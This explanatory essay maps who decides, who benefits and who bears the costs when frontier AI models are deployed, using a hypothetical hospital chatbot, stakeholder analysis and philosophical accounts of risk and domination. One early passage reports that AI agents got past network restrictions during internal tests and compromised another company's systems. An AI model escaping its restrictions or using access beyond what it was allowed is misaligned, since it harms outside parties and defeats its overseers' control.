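# Who decides and who bears the costs when frontier AI is deployed

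## Deployment decisions and the people they concern

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can summarise a text, write computer code or answer a medical question. Such models are scarce because they are expensive to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, therefore decide first whether anyone else may use these models and on what terms. The company that trains a model and makes this first decision is its developer. The decision affects people far beyond the developer's customers, including people who have never heard of the company.

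### How a model reaches people

The developer first collects and cleans a very large stock of text, images and other data, then trains the model on it for weeks or months using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Next, the developer refines the model on narrower data and rewards it for good answers. The developer or a customer then turns the model into a system people can use by adding an interface, filters, web access and other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as the system around it.

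The developer's own staff are often the first users. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely during development, and Anthropic put their average productivity gain at a factor of four. A developer can therefore benefit from a model well before release, but outsiders can also be harmed in that period. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own through software tools) got past network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests. The agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026).

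Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Some limit the term to models that nobody outside the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if the public can also buy access. The wider definition is better for working out who is affected, because a model sold to the public can still shape its successors.

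*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may use a model internally for the model's whole life and never release it. Some researchers expect this to become normal for models that can do AI research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question thought that companies would keep such models internal, and 20% thought that companies would deploy them publicly. The sample is small, but those who expected internal use gave concrete reasons: an internal model speeds up the company's own research, and competitors cannot copy a model they have no access to query.

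A period of limited access usually comes between internal use and general release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, lists access for trusted outside testers, trials on a fraction of users, and release in some products and countries before others. Seven developers disclosed the stages their model went through.

Limited access can also be permanent. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards in Fable 5 pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, and the company lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5. The arrangement was still in place in November, when, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude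 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in security or biomedical research could apply for the less restricted version. OpenAI did something similar that month with GPT-6 Cyber, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes as open only to approved security customers.

A developer can release a model to the public in several ways. It can offer the model in its own app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send questions to the model and get answers back. It can also sell access through intermediaries. Fable 5.2, for example, is available on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, as Goel reported in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. Or the developer can publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download,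 but it cannot then recall the copies.

Many people encounter a frontier model only through another firm's product, and the developer may know little about them. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses, said they lack key information from their customers about how much people use the models and for what.

A developer can also hold a model back or withdraw it. CBS News's *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The company was not satisfied with how well the model stayed within what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead nearly two months later.

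Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) presents this as the only way to be sure of complying. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) states that the directive did not order a general shutdown. American customers lost access because of how Anthropic decided to comply with an order that applied only to foreign nationals.

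All of these are deployment decisions, meaning choices to put a model to use, inside or outside the company, or to change, restrict or withdraw that use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses "deployment" more narrowly, to cover the release of AI systems as standalone models, applications or services. That excludes internal use, and therefore the Hugging Face incident.

It also makes a launch look like a single event, which it seldom is. OpenAI lists the release of GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, GPT-6 for everyone in ChatGPT from 7 October, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Each release followed earlier choices about which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and argue that the earlier ones can make the release inevitable.

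### A hospital and its chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' messages at night and tell them whether to wait, ring a nurse or come in. It pays an AI company for access to the company's model through an API, and its own technicians write the chatbot's instructions and connect it to the booking system. The AI company is the developer, and the hospital is the deployer, an organisation that uses a developer's model in its own product or work.

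After a year, the AI company replaces the model with a newer version, as the contract allows. The new version is cheaper to run and asks fewer follow-up questions, which most patients like. It also misses a few urgent cases the old version would have caught. One night it advises a man with chest pain to see his doctor on Monday. He has a heart attack on Sunday and survives.

A decision right is the recognised power to propose, approve, carry out, check, stop or reverse a decision. The AI company has the right to replace the model. The hospital's medical director approved the chatbot and can switch it off, but has no right to refuse the update and keep the old version. Patients have no decision rights. Deployers are usually in the hospital's position. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) observes that an organisation that starts using AI rarely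 makes all the relevant decisions about the system, and that the effects of some early design choices show only once the system is in use.

A beneficiary is a party that gains when someone takes a risk. The AI company saves on computing, and the hospital needs fewer nurses on the night line. Patients who get a quick and correct answer gain too.

An exposed party is one that a decision may harm, whether or not harm follows. Every patient who writes to the chatbot after the update is exposed, including the large majority who get good advice. One person can be both a beneficiary and an exposed party, which some accounts leave out. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) uses a similar example, in which radiologists read scans with the help of AI. It classes patients as the beneficiaries, clinicians as the users, and clinicians and medical facilities as those who decide. This division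 is sensible but incomplete, because a patient whose cancer the software misses is also an exposed party.

A cost-bearer is a party that is left with a cost after insurance, compensation and price rises have shifted it. Economists call this final division of a cost its incidence. Suppose the man's emergency stay costs $40,000. He pays $3,000 and loses a month's wages, and his insurer pays the hospital the other $37,000. The hospital earns money from the stay, and the insurer recovers its payment through next year's premiums. Most of the bill therefore falls on the insurer's members, few of whom have ever used the chatbot.

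### Who decides, who pays, and who has no say

People who argue about AI deployment often treat three questions as one: who decides, who pays, and who is affected without a say. Each can have a different answer. In the hospital case, the AI company decided on the update, the insurer's members paid most of the bill, and the man with chest pain was affected without a say.

The people who decide how frontier AI is deployed differ from those who bear the costs, partly because decisions pass down a chain of firms. Each firm chooses within limits set by the previous one, and the combined choices affect the person at the end. Contracts, insurance and prices then distribute the costs, regardless of who decided what. Having a say tends to depend on being a firm's customer or employee, and many affected people are neither.

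A new data centre for running AI models strains the local water and electricity supply, and *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) describes the environmental costs that fall on communities which did not choose to host it. City officials, technology companies and their advisers decide whether to build it. The paper's framework lists residents separately, as affected publics, "whether or not represented". A household's electricity bill could rise even if nobody in it uses a chatbot. Economists would call this cost an externality, because it falls on people who had no part in the decision that created it.

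Interests differ even within one organisation. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), professionals in medicine, law and journalism who discussed what they weigh when considering AI distinguished their own aims from those of their employers, which often care about cost and speed, and from the interests of "decision-subjects" such as patients and legal clients. For most purposes, then, the hospital in the invented case should not be treated as a single party, because its managers save money on the night line while its nurses see the patients who should have come in two days earlier.

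Who is legally responsible is a fourth question, and the answers to the other three do not determine it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents a hypothetical case. A company that transcribes doctors' speech updates its model. The update improves the product overall but makes it worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The errors enter patients' records, and a second company's model, which uses the records to estimate the risk of sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), begins to underestimate the risk for some patients. Doctors respond late. Several hospitals then stop using the sepsis product, though its maker changed nothing and may not know that the speech company exists.

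Patients or hospitals could sue the sepsis company, since its product is the one that visibly failed. To hold the speech company liable, they would have to trace the fault back to it, and Hopkins and colleagues note that no standard mechanism exists for auditing across such a chain. Large model providers can also impose contract terms that disclaim responsibility and leave the firms downstream to absorb the loss. Liability may therefore fall on a party that neither made the decision nor gained much by it, or there may be no liable party at all.

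The law can also impose duties on a party without giving the people affected any power. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) discusses Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, which will require deployers of certain high-risk systems to state which groups of people the system is likely to affect. If such a system contributes to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the deployer must also explain the system's role to the person concerned. If the hospital's chatbot fell under these rules, patients would learn more about it but still could not stop the update.

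### What a finished map looks like

A map of a deployment decision puts these answers side by side in a table. It has a row for each stakeholder, meaning anyone who can affect the decision or is affected by it. The "say" column records whether a party could influence the decision beforehand, with or without a right to decide. Redress means stopping, correcting or compensating a harm afterwards. The last column grades the evidence for the rest of the row. For the hospital case, with the model update as the decision, the table might look like this:

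| Party | Decision rights | Gains | Costs | Say | Redress | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company (developer) | Replaces or retires the model | Lower running costs | Small, unless customers leave or sue | Full | Rarely needs it | Strong on contract terms, weak on its reasons |
| Hospital managers (deployer) | Can switch the chatbot off; cannot refuse the update | Cheaper night service | Repairs, a possible lawsuit | None | Can change supplier or seek a discount | Strong: contract and minutes |
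| Night nurses | Can report bad answers | Fewer routine calls | Sicker patients who arrive late | None | Only through managers | Moderate: shift records |
| Patients who use the chatbot | None | Quick answers | Late treatment, lost wages | None | Complaint or lawsuit, if they can trace the cause | Weak: some complaints, no count of missed cases |
| Members of the health insurer | None | None | Higher premiums | None | None in practice | Weak: no record links claims to the chatbot |

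In this example, the evidence is weakest in the rows for the people with the least power. The same is often true in real cases, because companies keep records of their contracts but nobody has the job of counting missed heart attacks. Little evidence in a row therefore doesn't mean the harm is small. Rows that look well supported also need care, because what is publicly known about the June directive on Fable 5 comes largely from Anthropic, which disagreed with it.

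An analyst building the map first specifies a single decision and its date, then lists the parties, sorts them by role and identifies who holds each decision right. The next step is to trace each cost from whoever bears it first to whoever finally bears it. The analyst fills in say and redress after that, because whose say is missing only becomes clear once the costs have been traced. The analyst grades the evidence for each row throughout the process.

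## Listing everyone who affects or is affected by a deployment

Listing the parties to a decision is usually called stakeholder analysis, and it comes from business strategy. In *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984), R. Edward Freeman defined a stakeholder as any group or individual that affects or is affected by an organisation's pursuit of its objectives, including those that only could affect it. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) presents this alongside a narrower definition, which covers only those whose support the organisation needs to exist. In the hospital case, the narrower definition would include the AI company's investors but leave out the man with chest pain, because the company can exist without his support.

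Freeman's stakeholder map has the firm at its centre. A map of a deployment is centred on a decision, so it lists different people. It leaves out the AI company's landlord, who has a stake in the company but not in whether it updates a model. It includes the insurer's members, who will pay for the update even though they have no dealings with the company.

### Building the list

The work has five steps: fix the decision, follow the supply chain, follow the effects, merge duplicates, and test for omissions.

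Specifying the decision means writing down what someone chose, when, and what they could have chosen instead. "The hospital adopts a chatbot" and "the AI company replaces the model" are different decisions and produce different lists. Adoption affects one hospital's patients and nurses, while the replacement affects every firm that uses the same model through the API, so a bank's customers and a school's pupils may belong on the list too. The alternative matters because whether someone is affected depends on what the decision is compared with. The update left the man with chest pain worse off than the old version would have, but he may be no worse off than if there had been no chatbot, since he might have waited until Monday anyway.

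The analyst follows the supply chain back from the product to everyone who supplied a part of it, then forward to everyone who uses it. Hopkins and colleagues offer a checklist of six roles: infrastructure providers (chips, data centres and cloud services), data providers, model providers, intermediaries such as data-labelling and hosting firms, user-facing firms, and users and consumers. They derived these roles from existing datasets, earlier literature and information they collected about AI companies' products and services. The categories rest on expert judgement, so another team could reasonably divide the roles differently.

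The checklist is good for finding firms that customers never see. It also covers some people who don't think of themselves as involved, because Hopkins and colleagues include individuals among data providers and passive users among users. For example, Google built AI features into its Workspace business plans in January 2025, and customers could not opt out.

Hopkins and colleagues leave out legislatures, regulators, auditors and some researchers because, they argue, these groups stand outside the chain and have so far done little to shape it. That choice is harder to defend now than it was in 2025, because in June 2026 a US government directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone. An analyst should add any body with legal power over the model to the list.

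Households near a data centre and the insurer's members have no role in the chain either. To find them, the analyst has to start from what the system changes and ask whom each change affects. Value sensitive design, a method for taking human values into account when designing technology, separates direct stakeholders, who interact with a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without interacting with it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a standard from the engineering body IEEE that uses self-driving cars as an example. The standard lists drivers and pedestrians, but also taxi unions, disability advocates and parking enforcers. Few people would think to include parking enforcers without first asking how cars that can move themselves would affect a city's parking fines.

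*ECHO*, by Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, divides stakeholders into active and passive. Active stakeholders specify, build, deploy or operate a system. Passive stakeholders contribute nothing to it but may feel its effects strongly. This division is separate from the one between direct and indirect stakeholders, so an active stakeholder can be indirect. For example, someone who labelled training data for the hospital's chatbot contributed to it but may never use it, and an analyst who looks only for users will miss that worker.

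Contracts can hide such workers too. Ajmani and colleagues study what they call secondary stakeholders, people who influence AI systems without a direct contract. They interviewed 12 people for about an hour each: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. They examined the answers for three things they think meaningful participation requires, each depending on the one before: information, consent, and agency (the capacity to shape the results of participating).

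Three types of person emerged from the interviews. Reluctant data contributors would withdraw their data if they could. One volunteer moderator knew that companies were training models on her work, and thought she could only leave her online community or put up with it. Activists fight for better terms. One became an activist after she was asked to tag photographs of border crossings as a paid task. Well-intentioned practitioners are researchers and developers who try to inform people and get their consent. They can do this with a group of farmers in a field trial, but not with everyone whose writing ends up in a dataset. The interviewees disagreed about why. One researcher thought individual consent was impossible at that scale unless platforms improved. The moderator thought platforms already knew how to ask but had no reason to.

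The most instructive interviewee for compiling such a list is a paid content moderator who did not realise her work was training an AI system. An analyst reading the developer's contracts might never find her, and she could not have come forward because she did not know she was involved.

A sample of 12 people recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums cannot show how common these grievances are, and several of them knew far more about AI than most data contributors do. The definition of a secondary stakeholder also requires some influence on AI systems, so it excludes a household that only pays a higher electricity bill, even though that household is an indirect stakeholder.

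By this point the same party may be on the list several times. Microsoft, for example, sells both cloud computing and office software with AI in it. If the same managers weigh both businesses when they decide, Microsoft needs only one row, with both roles noted. Other entries need splitting, because two groups belong in one row only if the decision affects them in the same way and they have the same powers. The hospital's new model asks fewer follow-up questions. This matters little to patients who describe their symptoms well but a great deal to those writing in a second language, so "patients" should be at least two rows.

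One way to find omissions is to take a list of known harms and ask who could suffer each one without using the system. Under false content, Hopkins and colleagues mention the threat of voice cloning to customers of banks that identify callers by voice, and schools that close after a bomb threat in a synthetic voice. The pupils sent home are affected even though they have no place in the supply chain. Another way is to ask who the opposite decision would have affected. If the AI company had kept the old version, some patients would have given up halfway through its questions, so they belong on the list too.

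The analyst can also ask outsiders. Tantalaki and colleagues gave human participants and a language model short scenarios about biased systems in disease diagnosis and hiring, and asked what harms could follow. The answers varied with the setting and the kind of bias. Such answers record what people find plausible, so the analyst can use them to justify adding a row but not to estimate how large the harm is.

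### Whom managers heed

The common tools for ordering a long list of parties began as advice to managers. The power-interest grid, which textbooks usually trace to Aubrey Mendelow, sorts parties by how much power they have over the organisation and how much interest they take in what it does. Managers who use it are supposed to work closely with parties that have plenty of both, keep the powerful but uninterested satisfied, keep the interested but powerless informed, and spend little effort on the rest.

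Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, use three attributes. Power is the ability to bring about the outcome one wants. Legitimacy is the rightfulness of a claim by society's norms. Urgency is how time-sensitive and how critical the claim is. Salience, the priority that managers give to a claim, rises with the number of attributes that managers believe a party has. The combinations make seven classes, shown here with invented examples from the hospital case:

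| Class | Attributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | A sacked engineer who still has the passwords and has made no demands |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | A medical charity that would like free access |
| Demanding | Urgency | A man who emails daily to have the chatbot recommend his herbal remedy |
| Dominant | Power, legitimacy | The AI company's main investors |
| Dangerous | Power, urgency | Criminals who threaten to publish stolen patient messages |
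| Dependent | Legitimacy, urgency | Patients with chest pain |
| Definitive | All three | A health regulator that wants the missed cases explained within a week |

Suppose the AI company's managers have an hour to think about who cares about the update. On the grid, patients fall in the corner that gets the least effort, because they have no power over the company and show no interest in an update they haven't heard of. In the salience model, patients with chest pain have two attributes and rank level with the investors, but only if managers notice both attributes. A patient who doesn't know that the AI model has changed makes no claim, so managers see no urgency and the patient drops to the bottom group. Even a patient who complains loudly cannot reach the top class without power.

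This ranking may well describe accurately whom managers attend to, which is what Mitchell, Agle and Wood set out to explain. It becomes a problem when someone uses it to decide who matters. An analyst can instead use the same attributes to search the list for people who have legitimate and urgent claims but no power. Mitchell, Agle and Wood call these stakeholders dependent, and their examples include residents of the Alaskan coast after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, who had to rely on powerful allies or on the company's goodwill. The analyst should judge urgency from the harm itself, without waiting for a complaint.

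Hopkins and colleagues use power and urgency but leave out legitimacy. They argue that AI supply chains are too new and too little studied to have the legal and social processes that settle whose claims are legitimate. Omitting legitimacy suits their question of who manages to get a harm stopped, corrected, compensated or prevented, since power and urgency probably predict much of that. But identifying who lacks a say requires judging legitimacy too. Otherwise, the patient with chest pain and the man with the herbal remedy look the same, because both have urgent claims and no power. A provisional judgement is better than none, and an analyst can make one by asking whether a party has something at stake that law or ordinary morality already protects, such as their health.

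### Where the list stops

Ajmani and colleagues ask whether public-facing AI systems make everyone a stakeholder. Hopkins and colleagues would limit the term to parties with something at risk, but this definition excludes few people when one model answers medical questions, writes software and drafts letters to tenants.

Political philosophers call a version of this difficulty the boundary problem. Before a group can decide anything democratically, someone has to settle who belongs to it. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects. Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argued that whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, which in turn depends on who takes part and what they put on the agenda, so the outcome can't be used to work out who should have taken part. He concluded that the principle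 must include everyone whom any possible option could affect, which is practically everyone.

Suppose the AI company's managers discuss only whether to update the model in March or in May. The choice makes no difference to a hospital whose night line opens in June. The hospital would have gained a good deal if the company had kept selling the old version, but nobody raised that option. If only the options the managers discussed count, the hospital has no stake in the decision. On Goodin's reading it does, and I think most people would agree with him about the hospital even if they balk at including the whole world.

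*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but concludes that a principle that includes everyone cannot draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. The paper adds that if a right to take part rests on interests, it is far from obvious that everyone's right should be equal. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Torbjörn Tännsjö writes that philosophers disagree about this. Some want everyone affected to have an equal chance of taking part, and others want influence to be proportional to what each person has at stake. Tännsjö finds that proportional influence fits better if democracy is a way of adding up interests.

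These objections matter little when the aim is to list the affected parties, because adding a party to the list takes a few minutes and doesn't give it a vote. The analyst can use Goodin's wide reading to draft the list, then decide how much say each party should have once the size of each stake is clearer.

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone whom a decision binds, as a law binds those who must obey it. Companies bind people mostly through contracts and terms of service, so the hospital would have a claim and the household beside the data centre would not. Defenders of the principle can point out that people affect one another constantly. A new bakery may ruin the old one across the street, and few would give the old baker a vote on whether it opens. That is a good reason to be cautious about granting vetoes, but a poor one for leaving people off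 a list when their health is at stake, especially since a company can have unchecked power over people it has no contract with, which philosophers call domination.

The analyst still has to limit the list, and can do so by the size of an effect, its likelihood, and whether anyone can reverse it. Each of these criteria can mislead when used alone. Suppose late treatment after the update adds $400,000 a year to the claims of an insurer with two million members, and each member pays 20 cents more a year. A cut-off of one dollar per person would exclude all the members, and the list would omit the entire $400,000. The analyst should check size both per person and in total.

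Likelihood is harder to use. If the new model misses one urgent case in every 5,000 conversations, a cut-off of one in a thousand would exclude the patients who might die. Some industries set far lower limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death as broadly acceptable only below one in a million per plant per year. The paper also notes that frontier AI developers mostly use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk, which shows that a harm is possible but not how likely it is. So likelihood cut-offs for frontier AI will often be guesses.

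A workable rule is to keep a group on the list if it faces a large loss per person, a large total loss, or an irreversible loss, and the analyst can explain credibly how the decision could cause that loss. The analyst records the excluded groups in a note, with reasons, so that others can object.

The rule applies across borders. Data workers, users and victims of fraud may live in countries whose governments have no authority over the developer. The June directive on Fable 5 concerned access by foreign nationals, most of whom could not vote for the government that issued it. A list limited to people in the US would have left them out.

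Future people cannot object or appoint anyone to speak for them. If influence were proportional to stakes, they might also outweigh everyone alive, because there could be so many of them. Adding them to every list would be pointless, but reversibility helps to decide when they belong. The AI company can bring back the old model next week, so the update hardly concerns people born in 2060. If the company published the model's weights, nobody could recall the copies, so future people should have a row. A living person has to estimate what goes in that row, and the map should include that person's name.

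Many standards call for developers to list everyone who affects or is affected by a deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites an international standard for AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, whose list ranges from customers and suppliers to affected communities and society at large. The paper finds much less guidance on how to draw up such a list. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Companies can game the categories that regulators use to sort AI systems. Methods for involving affected people at the planning stage remain limited or little used, and it is unclear how to act on what those people contribute.

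The paper classes these three problems as failures to implement accepted practice, but treats a fourth, where to draw the boundary of a system, as a challenge to traditional risk management itself. Customers adapt frontier models and build them into other products, which blurs the line between user and producer, and there is no standard way to record which product depends on which model. This gap is probably the most serious of the four for anyone making a list, because a developer that does not know which hospitals run chatbots on its model cannot list their patients.

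## Sorting parties by who decides, who gains and who is exposed

After listing the parties, an analyst still has to work out how each one relates to the risk. In 2007 the philosophers Hélène Hermansson and Sven Ove Hansson published a simple model, with examples from the railways, that has three roles: the decision-maker, the beneficiary and the risk-exposed. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) explains that one person can hold two or all three of these roles.

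Hermansson and Hansson ask seven questions about how the roles relate. Here they are in plain words, with answers for the update to the hospital's chatbot:

1. How much do the exposed people gain from the risk? Most patients get quicker answers. The insurer's members gain nothing.
2. Is the division of risks and gains fair? Probably not, because the AI company keeps the saving on computing while patients face the missed cases.
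3. Could sharing the gains differently, or paying compensation, make it less unfair? The AI company could pay for a nurse to reread every message that mentions chest pain.
4. How far do the exposed people decide on the risk themselves? Not at all.
5. Can they get all the relevant information? No, since nobody told them that the model had changed.
6. Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include? Yes, such as a patient who arrives unconscious after a relative typed the message.
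7. Does the decision-maker gain from other people's exposure? Yes, through lower running costs.

Most of these are questions of fact, but answering the second requires a theory of fairness, and Hermansson and Hansson leave the choice of theory open. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, who apply the model to small nuclear reactors, judge fairness by the effect on people's basic capabilities, an idea they take from the economist Amartya Sen. By that standard, the man with chest pain lost a month of being able to work, drive or pick up his children, as well as a month's wages.

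*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) builds a procedure on the roles. The analyst first identifies the people concerned and gives them roles, then divides the roles more finely and looks for combinations that are ethically problematic. The last step is a longer deliberation about whether each individual's benefits outweigh that individual's risks, how risks and benefits are distributed, whose rights are at stake, and who has power over whom. It also covers people with minor roles, such as experts and journalists. Hansson intends the procedure to supplement the usual analysis of how likely and how severe a harm is.

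Weighing risks and benefits person by person can give a different answer from adding them up. Suppose 10,000 patients a year use the chatbot, and 500 of them write in a second language. The new model saves each patient a few minutes but misses six more urgent cases a year than the old one, five of them among those 500. In total, the time saved might outweigh six late treatments. The change might also be worthwhile for a fluent patient, whose extra risk of a missed urgent case is 1 in 9,500. It might not be for a patient writing in a second language, who saves the same few minutes but takes on an extra risk of 1 in 100.

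### Seven combinations and five relationships

Each party either has a role or doesn't, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. One of them is having no role at all, and such a party doesn't belong on the map. The other seven look like this:

| Roles | Example | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Decides, gains, exposed | A programmer who runs a downloaded model on her own files | Low, if nobody else is exposed |
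| Decides, gains | An AI company that updates a hospital's chatbot | High: other people run the risk |
| Decides, exposed | A volunteer who gives away a medical chatbot and could be sued over its answers | Moderate: the volunteer may be unable to pay |
| Gains, exposed | Patients who use the chatbot | Moderate: they may not know the risk, or may gain too little from it |
| Decides | A regulator that approves a system | Moderate: it may answer to nobody |
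| Gains | A rival company's customer who gets a price cut after the release | Low for the customer, but someone else runs the risk |
| Exposed | A household whose bank details criminals steal with a model's help | High: no gain and no say |

The situations in the two high-concern rows tend to occur together. If a company decides and gains without being exposed, someone else must bear the risk, and the analyst should look for that person before going further.

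It is hard to identify who gains from a risk when nobody profits from the danger itself. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), who apply these roles to AI, follow Hansson in counting those who would have to pay to reduce a risk as its beneficiaries. If a badly lit server room is dangerous to technicians, for example, its owner gains by saving the money that lamps would cost.

Knowing one party's roles is not enough to tell who depends on whom, so Douglas and colleagues use five relationships that the philosopher Jonathan Wolff distinguished in 2010.

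In individualism, the same party decides, gains and is exposed, as with the programmer in the table. Douglas and colleagues set this case aside because they are interested in what people owe one another.

In paternalism, one party decides while another both gains and is exposed to the risk. The paper's example is a generative AI system that designs an attachment for a surgical robot to suit one patient's operation. The developer decides how the system works, while the surgeon and patient benefit if the design is good and suffer if it is bad.

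Maternalism is the reverse arrangement, in which the party that decides also carries the risk and someone else gains. Douglas and colleagues rename it the guarantor relationship, to avoid suggesting that it has anything to do with gender. They cite Microsoft's promise to pay the legal costs of customers whose work with its AI tools turns out to infringe copyright. The example doesn't fit exactly, because Microsoft presumably gains too when the promise helps it sell the tools.

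In an externality, one party decides and gains while another is exposed. In Douglas and colleagues' surgical tool example, the developer decides and gains, and the worker who 3D-prints the attachment is exposed. A household that loses money to criminals using a model is a clearer case because, unlike the worker, it isn't paid.

In adjudication, three different parties hold the three roles. When a regulator allows a company to sell an AI system, the regulator decides, the company gains, and the public is exposed.

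Wolff's list is complete if each role has exactly one holder, because there are then only five possibilities: one party has all three roles, three parties have one each, or one party has two and another has the third, which can happen in three ways. A frontier model release has many holders of each role, so it contains several relationships at once. The developer's relationship with a subscriber is paternalistic, but its relationship with the household is an externality. An analyst should therefore label pairs of parties rather than the release as a whole.

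Externalities create moral hazard, the economists' term for people taking more risk when others will bear the loss. Suppose a release would earn a company $50 million and has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $100 million, twice the gain. But if lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company only $200 million of that billion, its own expected loss is $20 million, and it expects to come out $30 million ahead. The company has a financial reason to hold back only if it expects to pay more than half of the damage. Its managers can choose to release without being callous, because the $800 million that falls on others isn't in their budget.

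Real developers are exposed to some extent. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it may have been worried about outsiders, its own losses, or both, and people outside the company have no good way to tell which.

### When dependence becomes domination

Every relationship on Wolff's list except individualism makes someone dependent on the decision-maker. But patients depend on surgeons, and few would object to that in itself. Douglas and colleagues use the example of a robotaxi service to distinguish ordinary dependence from domination.

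When a company runs self-driving taxis in a suburb, its passengers depend on it because they are not expected to intervene in the driving. Douglas and colleagues do not count this as domination, since the passengers chose to get in and the company is accountable to them. They argue that the company does dominate pedestrians and other drivers, who did not choose to share the road with its cars. These people can keep the cars off their roads only by campaigning for a ban, and only traffic law limits how the company makes the cars behave.

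The test comes from the political theorist Frank Lovett, who holds that power over others is arbitrary to the extent that no effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned constrain it from outside. Traffic law constrains the taxi company in this way, so its power over pedestrians is only partly arbitrary.

Douglas and colleagues also think that a developer's ethical duties can keep dependence from turning into domination. The developer of the surgical system ought to reduce its risks and answer to patients for its results, and domination begins when the developer fails to do so. But then the developer's good behaviour is what protects the patients. Republican philosophers, who understand freedom as the absence of domination, have a standard counterexample in the enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes. He is still unfree, because the master could change his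 mind. A developer that keeps its duties only because it wants to is in the master's position. On a map, a voluntary promise should therefore count for less than an enforceable rule.

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) gives the fullest version of the argument, and Douglas and colleagues build on it. One of the paper's cases comes from Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 some residents threw rocks at Google's self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. A car had nearly hit one couple's ten-year-old son. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother said. The boy was unhurt, and Maheshwari and Nyholm think the complaint is about domination rather than injury. To identify domination, they look for dependence, a difference in power, and arbitrariness.

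The launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 can serve as a test case for this sorting. A criminal could use a capable model to look for a way into the old server where a dental practice keeps its patients' records, even if the practice has never used Fable 5. Anthropic designed the safeguards that limited what Fable 5 would help with.

The first premise is that the exposed person's safety depends on the party imposing the risk, and that escaping would be hard. A swimmer depends on her coach but can easily find another one. The dentist could escape only by taking the records offline, which might mean going back to paper. So the practice does depend on Anthropic's safeguards, but also on whoever wrote the server's software and on every other developer with a similar model. If a criminal could get the same help from a model that anyone can download, Anthropic's decision would make little difference to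 the dentist. The premise therefore holds only in part, and how far depends on what other help criminals can get.

The second premise, unequal power, is the easiest to establish here. Anthropic can expose the practice to a risk, and the practice has no comparable power over Anthropic. Maheshwari and Nyholm don't treat inequality as strictly necessary, since two drunk drivers on the same road can dominate each other, but when the risk is one-sided, the weaker party has nothing to bargain with.

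The third premise is that the power is arbitrary, meaning its holder can use it at will and with impunity. Maheshwari and Nyholm write that companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter rules, and that no law required anyone to consult the residents. Anthropic was more constrained, because the US government's June directive limited its power.

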